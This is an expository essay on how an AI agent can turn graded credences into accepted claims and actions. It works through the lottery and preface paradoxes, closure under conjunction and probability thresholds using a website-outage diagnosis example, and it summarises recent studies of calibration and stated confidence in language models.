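# How AI systems should turn graded credences into binary commitments and actions

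## Credence, acceptance and action

An AI system that works under uncertainty has to turn degrees of confidence into definite outputs. A medical model that puts the chance of kidney disease at 30% must still decide whether to recommend a test, and a software agent that is 60% confident of a diagnosis must still decide whether to run the repair. Philosophers study the human version of this problem when they ask how full belief, which a person either has or lacks, relates to partial belief, which comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls the proposed solutions "subtle, elegant and, unfortunately, incompatible". One difficulty is that several claims can each be probable but unlikely to all be true, so a rule that assesses them one at a time may accept too many.

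### An outage with three possible causes

Suppose an AI agent is investigating why a website has gone down and has narrowed the cause to three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to cause A, a faulty software release, 0.33 to cause B, a database failure, and 0.07 to cause C, a network fault. Such a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, among which an agent divides its confidence, is called a partition.

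The agent could also use a more detailed list. Suppose the database can fail in four ways, B1 to B4, which the agent considers equally likely. Each then gets a credence of 0.0825, and the four still sum to 0.33. The evidence about the outage is the same for both lists.

Suppose finally that the agent treats a claim as settled once its probability reaches 0.75. It then cannot treat A as settled, but it can treat "A or B" as settled, because "A or B" has a probability of 0.93. The 0.75 threshold is a stipulation. People who favour thresholds agree on little except that the value should be somewhere between 0.5 and 1, as Silva notes in *The Lockean Thesis* (2024), and they also dispute whether the same value should apply in every context.

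### Credence, coherence and calibration

An agent's credence is its degree of confidence in a claim, represented as a probability between 0 (certainty that the claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). The traditional way to measure a credence is by betting. An agent with a credence of 0.60 in A would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if A is true and nothing otherwise. This measure is imperfect because bets also depend on how much the agent can afford to lose. Someone who bets a few dollars on tomorrow's sunshine may refuse the same odds at several hundred dollars, even though she is just as confident.

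Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability. No credence falls below 0, a claim that must be true gets 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The best-known argument for these rules is that an agent who breaks them would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, an agent with credence 0.60 in A and 0.50 in "not A" would pay $1.10 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if A is true and one that pays $1 if A is false, and would lose $0.10 either way. Some philosophers deny that betting has any bearing on what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument from accuracy that doesn't depend on betting. Given certain assumptions about how to measure distance from the truth, any incoherent set of credences has a rival that is at least as close to the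 truth in every possible situation and closer in some.

When the agent learns something for certain, it conditions on the evidence. It drops the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescales the rest so that they again add up to 1:

Pr(X | E) = Pr(X and E) / Pr(E)

If a test rules out the network, A rises to 0.60/0.93, or about 0.65, and B to about 0.35. If the agent instead undoes the release and the site stays down, A is ruled out and B rises to 0.33/0.40 = 0.825, above the threshold. Evidence is often less decisive. An ambiguous log entry might raise B only to 0.50. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's more general rule then keeps the other causes in their old proportions, so A ends at about 0.45 and C at about 0.05.

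An agent's credences can be coherent, in that they fit one another, without being calibrated to the world. An agent is calibrated if, among all the claims to which it gives 0.60, 60% turn out true, and likewise for every other value. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a system can be perfectly calibrated by attaching its average accuracy to every answer. An agent that diagnoses 60% of outages correctly could write "0.60" on every report and be calibrated, but an engineer would learn nothing about which reports to trust. The agent could also be far too confident about database failures and underconfident about other failures. Such an agent lacks discrimination, the tendency to give correct answers more confidence than incorrect ones.

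### Believing, asserting, acting

An agent accepts a claim when it treats the claim as settled and is ready to assert it, store it or use it as a premise. An acceptance rule determines which claims to accept, given the credences. The 0.75 threshold is one such rule. An agent abstains when it declines to accept, answer or act. The outage agent abstains on A because neither A, at 0.60, nor "not A", at 0.40, reaches the threshold.

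The encyclopedia reports objections to reserving acceptance for claims with a credence of 1, and two of them seem hard to answer. First, an agent with a credence of 1 should take a bet that wins a dollar if the claim is true and loses a million if it is false. Hardly anyone would take that bet on Millard Fillmore having been the thirteenth American president, however firmly they believe it. Second, conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so the agent could not retract the claim when new evidence came in. To be both useful and revisable, acceptance has to be possible at credences below 1.

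Most of the philosophical literature calls acceptance full or outright belief, but Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, distinguishes the two. On his account, practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and an agent may accept things it does not believe. For example, an engineer who expects a repair to take two hours may still schedule the night's staff on the assumption that it will take until morning.

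Belief should also be distinguished from the assertions and actions that usually go with it. Functionalists define a belief by its typical causes and effects. In the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on belief, a belief combines with a desire to produce an intention to act, and it produces an assertion in conditions that favour sincere speech. Acting and asserting therefore have different conditions. With a credence of 0.60 that the release caused the outage, the outage agent may sensibly undo the release if that takes five minutes and does no harm, but it should not write in the incident record that the release was the cause. It may report "the release or the database" as the cause at 0.93 and still have good reason not to delete the network logs.

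In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the stated probabilities and decisions of language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability captured everything the model had gathered about the patient, also knowing the decision would not improve a forecast of the true diagnosis. A statistical test found that it did improve the forecast in all sixteen pairings of model and task. Knowing the decision reduced the forecast's error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model in the study, but by only 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and part of that smaller reduction could be noise.

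*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cruder mismatch. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, had to move through a grid of walls to fetch a key and reach a goal. In three failures that the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way anyway. Three chosen cases cannot show how common this is. Okcu and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices, then calculated how much value each action lost compared with the best action under those beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it. The decoded beliefs became vaguer with reasoning, so it seems to have helped the model act on its beliefs without making them more precise.

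The wording of a decision can also change what a model chooses. An agent that maximises its average payoff would make the same choice whether given a rule to act above 33%, a bet at two to one, or an instruction to count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that weaker models chose differently under the three descriptions and often demanded more confidence when the choice was presented as a bet. These differences mostly disappeared in the strongest models.

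### Why have yes-or-no states at all

An agent with coherent credences and values for the possible outcomes can choose by expected utility. It averages the values of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. This procedure doesn't use acceptance, so defenders of yes-or-no states have to explain what purpose those states serve. Philosophers call this the Bayesian challenge, and some have concluded that the concept of full belief is outdated.

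One reason to turn graded credences into binary commitments is that actions are discrete. A repair command, for example, either runs or doesn't. But an agent can already choose a single action from graded credences by maximizing expected utility. The discreteness of actions therefore shows that the agent's output must be definite, but leaves open whether anything before the output must be.

Limits on memory and reasoning give a better reason. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a computer system have 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers, and a complete set of credences needs a number for each. An agent that accepts answers to ten of the questions has 1,024 combinations left to consider. The philosopher Gilbert Harman held that people have very few explicit degrees of belief, and other sceptics add that such degrees would be too hard to reason with. *Outright belief* defines belief for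 an agent with such limits, using two sets of credences. Theoretical credences track how much justification the agent has for a claim, and practical credences guide its decisions. To believe a claim outright is to be stably disposed to give it a practical credence of 1 for all normal purposes.

Whether this saves effort is disputed. *Belief and cognitive limitations* (2015) argues that the appeal to binary beliefs does not work. Staffel (2019), in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, examines a procedure in which a thinker updates her other credences as if she had learned her outright beliefs for certain. She argues that this procedure conflicts with the simplifying role beliefs are meant to play, and that the strategies which do simplify reasoning can leave a thinker's attitudes incoherent, both at one moment and over time. Kinney, in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, argues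 that Staffel's model of the procedure is as computationally intractable as exact conditioning, and proposes a different model. Labelling a claim "accepted" therefore saves an agent work only if the agent then stops computing with the alternatives, and doing so risks incoherence.

The remaining reason is communication. A ticketing program may have one field for the root cause, and an engineer whom the agent wakes at night needs to know which system to look at. The agent can instead report "60% the release", which is also a definite statement, but it is about a probability and leaves the choice of cause to the recipient. A person can make that choice more easily than a program with a single field can.

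### What stands in for credence in a language model

Unlike the outage agent, a language model does not come with stated credences. Matta and colleagues treat a model's credence as a hidden quantity that nobody can read directly from the network. Researchers estimate it in four main ways.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a model assigns, at each step of writing, to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To score an answer, researchers ask the model whether the answer is true and divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

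*Agreement among samples* uses the randomness in a model's output. Researchers ask the model the same question perhaps ten or sixteen times, group the answers by meaning and calculate the share that agree. This share measures how often the model produces an answer. Reading it as a credence requires assuming that variation in the output reflects uncertainty about the world, but a model that repeats the same mistake every time will score 1.

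The simplest signal is *stated confidence*, the number or verbal label a model gives when asked how confident it is. Smaller models do this badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

*Probes* are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity. Most give a graded score, but the probe in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts claims directly into belief, disbelief and suspension, without an externally imposed probability cutoff. A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's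 sampled answers would disagree. In nine of eleven tests on factual recall, the probe at the earliest informative layer did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question.

These signals can disagree sharply. Ghosh and colleagues compared three of them, leaving out token probabilities, and found a rank correlation of 0.086 between stated confidence and probe scores (1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation). Two ways of asking the models also gave different results. When a wrong answer lost two points and a right one earned one, models declined to answer 26.8% of the questions on which they had claimed at least 90% confidence. All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had at most 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not generalize well to current frontier systems.

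The signals also don't reliably behave like probabilities. Matta and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and added up its stated confidence in the mutually exclusive answers it gave to a question. The total should be 1, but it was off by about 5 on average. Agreement among samples adds up correctly by construction, but it broke another rule. On 31% of two-step questions, the model showed more confidence in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step alone, with the first step already supplied. This is incoherent, because getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right.

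Smolin and Wilder asked nine models about kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles and the results of social-science experiments. Each model received sixteen differently worded requests, some for probabilities and some for decisions. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden degree of belief per case could predict a model's answers. This belief predicted the strongest models' answers well, and one stated probability captured over 90% of the belief's predictive power. In weak models, a stated probability was a much poorer guide.

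In a further test, two of the models each reasoned about a case several times before being asked for a probability. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model had written. A model's credence in this sense depends on both the model and the text already in its context, so the same agent, restarted on the same outage, may not arrive at 0.60 again.

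## Why accepted claims can be jointly improbable

Even an agent with coherent and calibrated credences can go wrong when it turns them into accepted claims. For example, the outage agent with the longer list of causes accepts claims at a threshold of 0.75. "Not B1", the claim that the first database fault is not the cause, has a credence of 0.9175, as do "not B2", "not B3" and "not B4". "Not C", the claim that a network fault is not the cause, has a credence of 0.93. The agent therefore accepts all five claims. Since it is certain that one of the six causes is the true one, these claims together entail A, the faulty release. But A has a credence of only 0.60, which is below the threshold.

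"Not C and not B1" has a credence of 0.8475. Each further claim lowers the credence of the conjunction by only 0.0825, so no single addition looks reckless. Adding "not B2" brings it to 0.765, which is still above the threshold. Adding "not B3" brings it to 0.6825, and adding "not B4" brings it to 0.60.

The problem also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. If it lists only A, B and C, its credence in "not B" is 0.67, which is too low for acceptance. It does accept "not C", but nothing it accepts implies A.

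The agent gets from the five claims to A by closure under conjunction, the requirement that anyone who accepts X and accepts Y also accepts "X and Y". An agent that follows this requirement has to record the release as the cause, and if its credences are calibrated, it will be wrong in 40% of such cases. Without this requirement, the agent can stop at the five separate claims, but anyone who reads them in the incident record can still deduce A.

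### Kyburg's lottery

The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the best-known version of this problem at a logic meeting in 1959 and published it in his 1961 book, *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*. *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) quotes a later statement of his, which uses a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. If a claim can be probable enough to accept without being certain, this one should be accepted. But the same is true of every other ticket, and the conjunction of all million claims is that no ticket will win.

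Three principles clash here:

- High probability suffices: an agent may accept any claim whose probability reaches some threshold below 1.
- Closure under conjunction: an agent that accepts two claims also accepts their conjunction.
- No contradictions: an agent may not accept a claim that cannot be true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* derives the clash for a lottery with 100 tickets and a threshold of 0.99. The agent accepts that some ticket will win, because that is certain. It also accepts of each ticket that it will lose, because that has a probability of exactly 0.99. By closure, it must then accept that all 100 tickets will lose, and also that all 100 will lose and one will win, which is a contradiction. The three principles are therefore inconsistent, although any two of them are consistent.

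A small lottery can have this effect. Lissia's *Against Belief Closure* describes a diner who always orders one of the day's three specials, which are pizza (0.4), pasta (0.4) and roast beef (0.2). At a threshold of 0.6, his companion should accept that the diner won't have pizza, that he won't have pasta and that he won't have roast beef, although the diner is certain to have one of them. Many readers will find 0.6 too low for acceptance. Raising the threshold blocks this case, but Kyburg's case shows that the problem returns with more tickets.

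Kyburg gave up closure under conjunction, and he called the habit of insisting on it everywhere "conjunctivitis". He also argued that refusing to accept anything uncertain would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

### Makinson's preface

In 1964 David Makinson, then a graduate student who had not heard of Kyburg's work, noticed that Raymond Wilder, in the preface to his mathematics textbook, took responsibility for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". Wilder presumably believed each statement in the book, since he had written it, but he also believed that some were false. He was probably right, as a 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections.

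Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author whose book makes statements s1 to sn. The author believes each statement and also believes "not (s1 and … and sn)". These n + 1 beliefs cannot all be true, but each seems rational because the author has checked every statement and readers have found mistakes in earlier books. Makinson tentatively proposes that each belief can be rational even if the whole set is not. He notes the unwelcome implication that the author would have to change some of these beliefs to make the set rational.

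Nothing in the story mentions probabilities. Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, therefore state the inconsistent principles in terms of evidence:

- Sufficient evidence for belief: an agent should believe any claim for which the strength of the evidence exceeds some threshold.
- Belief aggregation: an agent that rationally believes two claims also rationally believes their conjunction.
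- No belief in contradictions: nobody can rationally believe a claim that cannot be true.

If the evidence is strong enough to justify believing every statement in the book and the preface's admission that the book contains at least one error, the author believes both that the book is free of error and that it is not.

The lottery puzzle differs from the preface puzzle because the rules of a lottery guarantee that one of the claims "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on is false. A book's statements may all be true, in which case the preface is wrong, but the author has good reason to expect an error somewhere. The philosopher Frank Ramsey made a similar point in 1929 when he remarked that people can be "nearly certain that one is false and nearly certain of each".

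The puzzles also challenge different halves of the Lockean thesis, the view that a claim should be believed if and only if its credence reaches a threshold below 1. As Silva explains, someone troubled by the lottery can deny that a high credence is sufficient for belief, and so refuse to believe of any ticket that it will lose. That reply works less well for the preface, because the author has checked every statement and it is hard to deny that she may believe each one. Closure then requires her to believe their conjunction, which is improbable, so keeping closure means denying that a high credence is necessary for belief.

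Like the author's claims, the outage agent's five accepted claims could all be true, and the chance that they are is 60%. Unlike the author, the agent cannot also accept that at least one of its claims is false, because its credence in that is 0.40, which is below the threshold. Its accepted claims are therefore consistent, and closure makes it overconfident without leading to a contradiction. This agent is harder to correct than one in a lottery, because a check for contradictions in its records would find nothing wrong.

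### How far a conjunction can fall

Two bounds limit the credence of a conjunction. The upper bound follows because a conjunction is true only if every part of it is true, so it cannot be more probable than its least probable part. For the lower bound, call 1 minus a claim's credence its error probability. A conjunction is false only if at least one part is false, and the probability of that cannot exceed the sum of the error probabilities. The sum may overstate it, because it counts a case in which two claims fail together twice. For claims with credences p1 to pn, therefore:

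1 − [(1 − p1) + … + (1 − pn)] ≤ Pr(all n claims are true) ≤ the smallest of p1, …, pn

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower bound is 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the lower bound holds for every valid argument with finitely many premises, which means that the conclusion's error probability cannot exceed the sum of the premises' error probabilities. Only premises that the conclusion needs count toward this sum. If the outage agent infers only that the network is not at fault, the doubt about B1 to B4 is irrelevant and the error probability remains 0.07. To infer A, the agent needs all five claims, whose error probabilities add up to 0.40.

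The outage agent's conjunction has a credence of exactly 0.60, its lower bound. Only one cause is the true one, so no two of the five claims can be false together, and the probability that one of them is false equals the sum of their individual error probabilities. If the claims had been independent, their conjunction would have had a credence of about 0.66. Ruling out the items on a list one by one therefore gives the conjunction the lowest credence that the individual credences allow.

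With more claims, the bounds on the conjunction's credence move far apart. If an agent accepts 20 claims, each with credence 0.95, the conjunction can have any credence from 0 to 0.95, depending on how the errors are related.

| How the errors are related | Probability that all 20 claims are true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one claim is always wrong | 0 |
| The claims are independent | 0.36 |
| Half of each claim's error probability comes from one shared source | 0.58 |
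| All the claims fail together or not at all | 0.95 |

The top row is a lottery with 20 tickets. The independent figure is 0.95^20. In the mixed case, all 20 claims rely on one log file, which has a 2.5% chance of being corrupt. If it is corrupt, every claim is false. Otherwise, the claims fail independently, each with a probability of about 2.6%, so the total error probability for each claim is still 5%. The probability that all are true is then 0.975 × 0.974^20, or about 0.58. In the bottom row, the log file is the only source of error.

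Each claim has a credence of 0.95 in every row, so an agent that looks only at the separate credences cannot tell which row applies to it. Positive correlation makes it more likely that all the claims are true, but it also means that when any are false, more of them tend to be false together. In the bottom row, the agent has a 5% chance of being wrong about every claim.

It takes more independent claims than lottery tickets to produce an outright inconsistency. At a threshold of 0.95, 20 tickets are enough. If an author's claims are independent and each has a credence of 0.95, "at least one of these is false" reaches the threshold only at the 59th claim. The conjunction of the claims becomes more likely false than true well before that point.

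### When accepted claims must be consistent

The lower bound also yields a guarantee. If an agent accepts k claims and each has a credence above 1 − 1/k, the claims can all be true together. The proof takes three steps:

1. Each claim has an error probability below 1/k.
2. The k error probabilities therefore add up to less than 1.
3. By the lower bound, the conjunction has a probability above 0, so it is possible, and it is also compatible with everything of which the agent is certain.

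For two claims, the condition is that each has a credence above 0.5. For three, each needs a credence above 0.667. The diner's companion accepts three claims, but two of them have credences of only 0.6, so they don't meet the condition. A credence of exactly 1 − 1/k in each of k claims is not enough. In a fair lottery with k tickets and one winner, each claim "ticket i will lose" has exactly that probability, but the k claims cannot all be true.

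This result does not restore closure, because it guarantees only that the conjunction is possible, and closure requires the agent to accept it. The outage agent's five claims all have credences above 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, so they are consistent, but their conjunction has a credence of 0.60, which is below the acceptance threshold. Twenty claims at 0.951 also satisfy the condition, yet their conjunction may have a credence of only 0.02. An agent that accepted it would be treating a claim it considers almost certainly false as settled.

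The guarantee also holds only for a limited number of claims. With a threshold of 0.75, any three accepted claims can all be true together, and so can any four if the credence in each is strictly above 0.75. An agent that stores the claims it accepts will soon have more than four.

### Why a higher threshold does not help

Raising the threshold increases the number of claims needed to form a jointly improbable set, but any threshold t below 1 still allows one. In a fair lottery with one winner and at least 1/(1 − t) tickets, each ticket has at most a 1 − t chance of winning, so "this ticket will lose" meets the threshold. A threshold of 0.99 requires 100 tickets, and a threshold of 0.999999 requires a million, the number in Kyburg's example. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, gives the corresponding figures for the claims in a book. If each claim has a probability of 0.99, the conjunction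 of two claims is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.98, and the conjunction of three at least 0.97. With 100 claims, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

The outage example has the same problem as the lottery. Suppose the agent raises its threshold to 0.99, and the release contained 60 code changes that are equally likely to have caused the outage. Each change then has a credence of 0.01, so the agent accepts that change 1 did not cause the outage, and likewise for the other 59. Together these claims entail that the release was not the cause, although the agent still gives A 0.60. If the agent instead divided the other 0.40 into 40 equally likely possibilities and ruled out each one, it would conclude that the release was the cause. A fixed threshold thus lets the agent reach either conclusion, provided it can describe the alternatives in enough detail.

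The agent could instead raise the threshold as the number of claims grows. To guarantee a credence of at least 0.95 in a conjunction of 20 claims without knowing how their errors are related, it would need a credence of at least 0.9975 in each. But it would then have to know in advance how many claims it will combine, and a claim that met the threshold for a short report might not meet it for a long one.

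A threshold of exactly 1 ensures that any finite set of accepted claims has a joint probability of 1, but almost no claims meet it. The guarantee does not extend to infinite sets. The philosopher Martin Smith points out that in a lottery with infinitely many tickets, each ticket can have a probability of 1 of losing even though one of them wins.

### Which inferences preserve high probability

Lissia and Sprenger prove that the preface paradox also arises for an author who never conjoins her claims but uses modus ponens, the inference from "X" and "if X then Y" to "Y". She accepts that "at least one claim in this book is false", which is logically equivalent to "if the last claim is true, then at least one of the others is false". She also accepts the last claim, so modus ponens gives "at least one of the others is false". Repeating the step removes one claim at a time, until she accepts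 that the first claim is false while still accepting that it is true.

The outage agent needs only one such step. It accepts "neither B1 nor B2" with credence 0.835 and "if neither B1 nor B2, then A", read as "B1, B2 or A", with credence 0.765. Modus ponens then yields A, which has credence 0.60. An agent therefore can't avoid the problem just by not conjoining accepted claims.

In the 1990s and 2000s, the logicians James Hawthorne and David Makinson worked on the question of which inferences are safe. Take a threshold t and say that x is a probable consequence of a if Pr(x | a) is at least t. An inference rule preserves high probability if its conclusion passes the threshold whenever all its premises do, for every threshold above 0 and every way of assigning probabilities. Hawthorne proposed a set of six such rules, called system O. Two of them are trivial, and the other four are these:

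- *Weakening the conclusion.* Whatever follows logically from a probable consequence is also a probable consequence. An agent that accepts "not C" may accept "not C, or B1".
- *Learning part of a conjunction.* If "x and y" is a probable consequence of a, then y is a probable consequence of "a and x".
- *Combining exclusive cases.* If x is probable given a and also given b, and a and b cannot both be true, then x is probable given "a or b". The probability in the combined case is a weighted average of the other two, so it cannot fall below both.
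- *Conjoining with a certainty.* If x is a probable consequence of a, and y is certain given a, then "x and y" is a probable consequence of a.

Closure under conjunction holds only in a limited form. An agent that accepts an uncertain claim may also accept its conjunction with a certain one, but in general it may not accept the conjunction of two uncertain claims just because it accepts each of them.

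Some rules outside system O are hard to give up. One is cautious monotony, which requires that if x and y are both probable consequences of a, y stays probable after x is learned. The outage agent violates this rule. It accepts "neither B1 nor B2" at 0.835 and "none of B3, B4 and C" at 0.765. If a test then confirms the first claim, the agent's credence in the second falls to 0.60/0.835, or about 0.72, and it has to withdraw the second claim even though it had already accepted what the test confirmed.

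In 2007 Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured that system O generates every rule with finitely many premises that preserves high probability. Jeff Paris and Richard Simmonds disproved this two years later by finding an infinite family of further rules. One of the simplest concerns three mutually exclusive possibilities, A, B and C. If x is probable given "A or B", given "A or C" and given "B or C", then it is probable given "A, B or C". Adding up the three conditions counts each possibility twice, so halving the total gives the conclusion, but the rule does not follow from the six rules of O.

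These results concern inferences that lose no probability. Makinson also compares inferences that do, and conjunction is one of the milder ones, because a conjunction's error probability is never more than the sum of its two premises' error probabilities. Adding an arbitrary new premise can reduce a conclusion's probability much further. For example, "A or B" has a credence of 0.93, which falls to 0 if the agent learns that the network was at fault. Makinson calls conjunction a "lossy" rule, like the compression of a digital image, in which a small loss is tolerable if the original is sharp and isn't compressed too often. An agent that conjoins two claims with credences of 0.99 can be sure that the result has a credence of at least 0.98. To use the rule this way, the agent has to keep the credences of its accepted claims, or at least a running total of their error probabilities, so it cannot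 treat an accepted claim as certain.

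## Keeping the threshold and giving up closure

Many defenders of the Lockean thesis respond to these puzzles by rejecting closure. They treat a conjunction as a separate claim with its own probability, so an agent may accept each part without accepting the whole. The outage agent can then keep its five claims without naming the release as the cause.

### The case against closure

*Levi and the Lottery* (Olsson 2006) describes Kyburg's version. The agent starts with a set of assumptions, adds every sentence that is probable enough given those assumptions, and never adds conjunctions of the new sentences. In the million-ticket lottery, it adds a million predictions that cannot all be true. Kyburg tolerated this because each prediction on its own is compatible with the starting assumptions.

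The philosopher Richard Foley started from the view that talk of belief is "a simple way of categorizing our degree of confidence" (quoted in Silva). If that is right, the rules for belief have to follow from the rules for confidence, and high confidence in each part of a conjunction does not guarantee high confidence in the whole. David Christensen similarly allows yes-or-no beliefs but applies the requirements of rationality directly to degrees of confidence, according to the review of his *Putting Logic in its Place* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

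The best argument for this position is that closure would require an agent that accepts many uncertain claims to accept their conjunction too, even when the agent can see that the conjunction is probably false.

Kowalewska (2021), in *Reasoning Without the Conjunction Closure*, compares this with an engineering failure. In 1991 a Patriot missile-defence system in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, counted time in tenths of a second, which its 24-bit register could not store exactly. Each count was off by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours the clock was off by 0.34 seconds, so the system's estimate of a Scud missile's position was off by about half a kilometre. The system failed to detect the missile, and 28 people died. Kowalewska argues that anyone who tolerates small errors in single values should not expect every calculation that combines them to be correct.

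Critics object that the agent ends up with beliefs that cannot all be true. It might believe X, Y and "not both X and Y". Kowalewska replies that a sufficiently high threshold, such as 0.8, rules out this trio. Larger inconsistent sets remain possible. She accepts them because an agent that expects some of its beliefs to be false has no reason to insist that they could all be true.

Olsson finds it hard to see how anyone could rationally enter such a state on purpose. He cites a trilemma that the philosopher Isaac Levi put to Kyburg, under which an agent that accepts whatever is probable must give up that rule, stop caring about error, or deny that accepting a claim removes doubt about it.

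### Belief that leaves room for doubt

Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, build on Foley's proposal that believing a claim means only being confident enough of it, so they in effect deny that belief removes doubt. An agent with such beliefs can coherently believe of every ticket that it will lose and also believe that one will win, because it never treats the predictions as settled.

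Hawthorne and Bovens use versions of the lottery and the preface to connect what an agent believes with how confident it is. In a fair lottery with one winner, an agent that believes "this ticket will lose" when there are four tickets but not when there are three must have a threshold above 0.667 and no higher than 0.75. An observer could locate the outage agent's threshold this way without asking it for a number.

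Olsson objects that these beliefs have no use. He asks why the agent should separate them from its other opinions if it never adds them to its settled assumptions. The objection matters for a software agent, which writes incident records for people to use. A short list of probable claims partly answers the objection, since it helps an engineer decide where to look. But the engineer will also want to draw conclusions from the list, and without closure it is unclear which ones she may draw.

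### Reasoning with confidence levels

Kowalewska illustrates the difficulty with two friends, one of whom has promised to go for a walk if he is free and the weather is good. He believes he will be free tomorrow and believes the weather will be good. But he does not believe both things together, so he refuses to conclude that they will go, which sounds absurd.

Foley answered that people can reason with attitudes other than belief. Kowalewska doubts that this helps, since the same puzzles may arise for those attitudes. She answers instead that rejecting closure as a general rule still leaves most everyday conjunctions acceptable. If ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.99, their joint probability is about 0.90, and an agent may accept the conjunction after checking that this is high enough.

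James Hawthorne proposed a check without numbers, in which the agent accepts a conjunction if it is at least as confident of it as of something it already believes. Kowalewska points out that comparing two ten-part conjunctions may be as hard as estimating each of them. She proposes a rougher method:

1. Choose a few levels of confidence. Her main example has seven, at 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, with the two extremes reserved for certainties.
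2. Round the credence of each claim to the nearest level.
3. Multiply the levels of the claims and round the result.
4. Accept the conjunction if its level is above the threshold level.

In practice the agent can check a conjunction against a few memorised patterns instead of multiplying. For example, with the threshold at the 0.5 level, a conjunction passes if at most four of its claims are at 0.9 and the rest are certain. It also passes if one claim is at 0.9, one is at 0.7 and the rest are certain. The agent needs six such patterns for a scale of 11 levels and 18 for a scale of 15.

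Multiplying is correct only for independent claims. For dependent ones, Kowalewska has the agent rate each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. The outage agent gives "not B1" 0.9175, "not B2" given "not B1" 0.91, and so on, and all five values round to 0.9. The level nearest to its threshold of 0.75 is 0.7, so a conjunction must reach the 0.9 level, which requires a product above 0.8. The agent therefore accepts any two of its claims together (0.81) but not three (0.73), and it never reaches A. The method is slightly too strict here, because the exact credence in "none of B1, B2 and B3" is 0.7525, just above the threshold.

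Kowalewska tested the method in a simulation. She drew a million probabilities evenly from between 0.5 and 1, treated them as the credences of independent beliefs, and formed 10,000 conjunctions of two to four beliefs each. A conjunction counted as acceptable if the exact product of its probabilities exceeded 0.5. She compared this standard with the results from the levels and from closure, which accepts every conjunction.

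| Method | Correct verdicts | Share of accepted conjunctions that deserved it | Share of deserving conjunctions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 32% | 32% | 100% |
| 7 levels | 87% | 98% | 59% |
| 15 levels | 93% | 99.7% | 77% |

With seven levels the agent almost never accepts an improbable conjunction, but it misses 41% of those it should accept. The comparison with closure also overstates the method's gain. Only 32% of the conjunctions should have been accepted, so an agent that accepted none would have been correct 68% of the time. The rise from 68% to 87% is a fairer measure of the gain.

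More levels bring the method closer to exact calculation: it gives the correct verdict 98% of the time with 51 levels and 99.9% with 1,001. The method is less accurate for longer conjunctions, and higher thresholds require more levels for the same accuracy. Closure also does worse at a high threshold. When every belief had a probability of at least 0.95 and the conjunction had to reach 0.95 too, closure gave the correct verdict about 22% of the time. The simulation included only independent claims, so its error rates do not apply to an agent whose claims share a source.

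### When an agent can accept a long conjunction

An agent can avoid the calculation altogether if it is confident enough of each claim. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio, in *How to believe long conjunctions of beliefs*, turn the lower bound on a conjunction's probability into a requirement for its parts. To guarantee that a conjunction of n claims has a probability of at least r, each claim needs a probability of at least

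s = (n + r − 1)/n

This holds however the claims depend on one another. With r = 0.75, the outage agent needs each claim to have a probability of at least 0.917 to accept three together, and at least 0.9375 to accept four. Its least probable claims have a probability of 0.9175, so it may accept any three together but not any four.

The required confidence rises quickly with the number of claims. For r = 0.8, the agent needs a confidence of 0.98 in each of ten claims, or 0.9998 in each of a thousand. Bonzio and colleagues call this position "quasi-dogmatism" because the agent may believe only what it is nearly certain of. They suggest that a judge who wants a whole body of evidence to be credible may apply this standard to each item, but they leave open whether it is defensible for belief in general.

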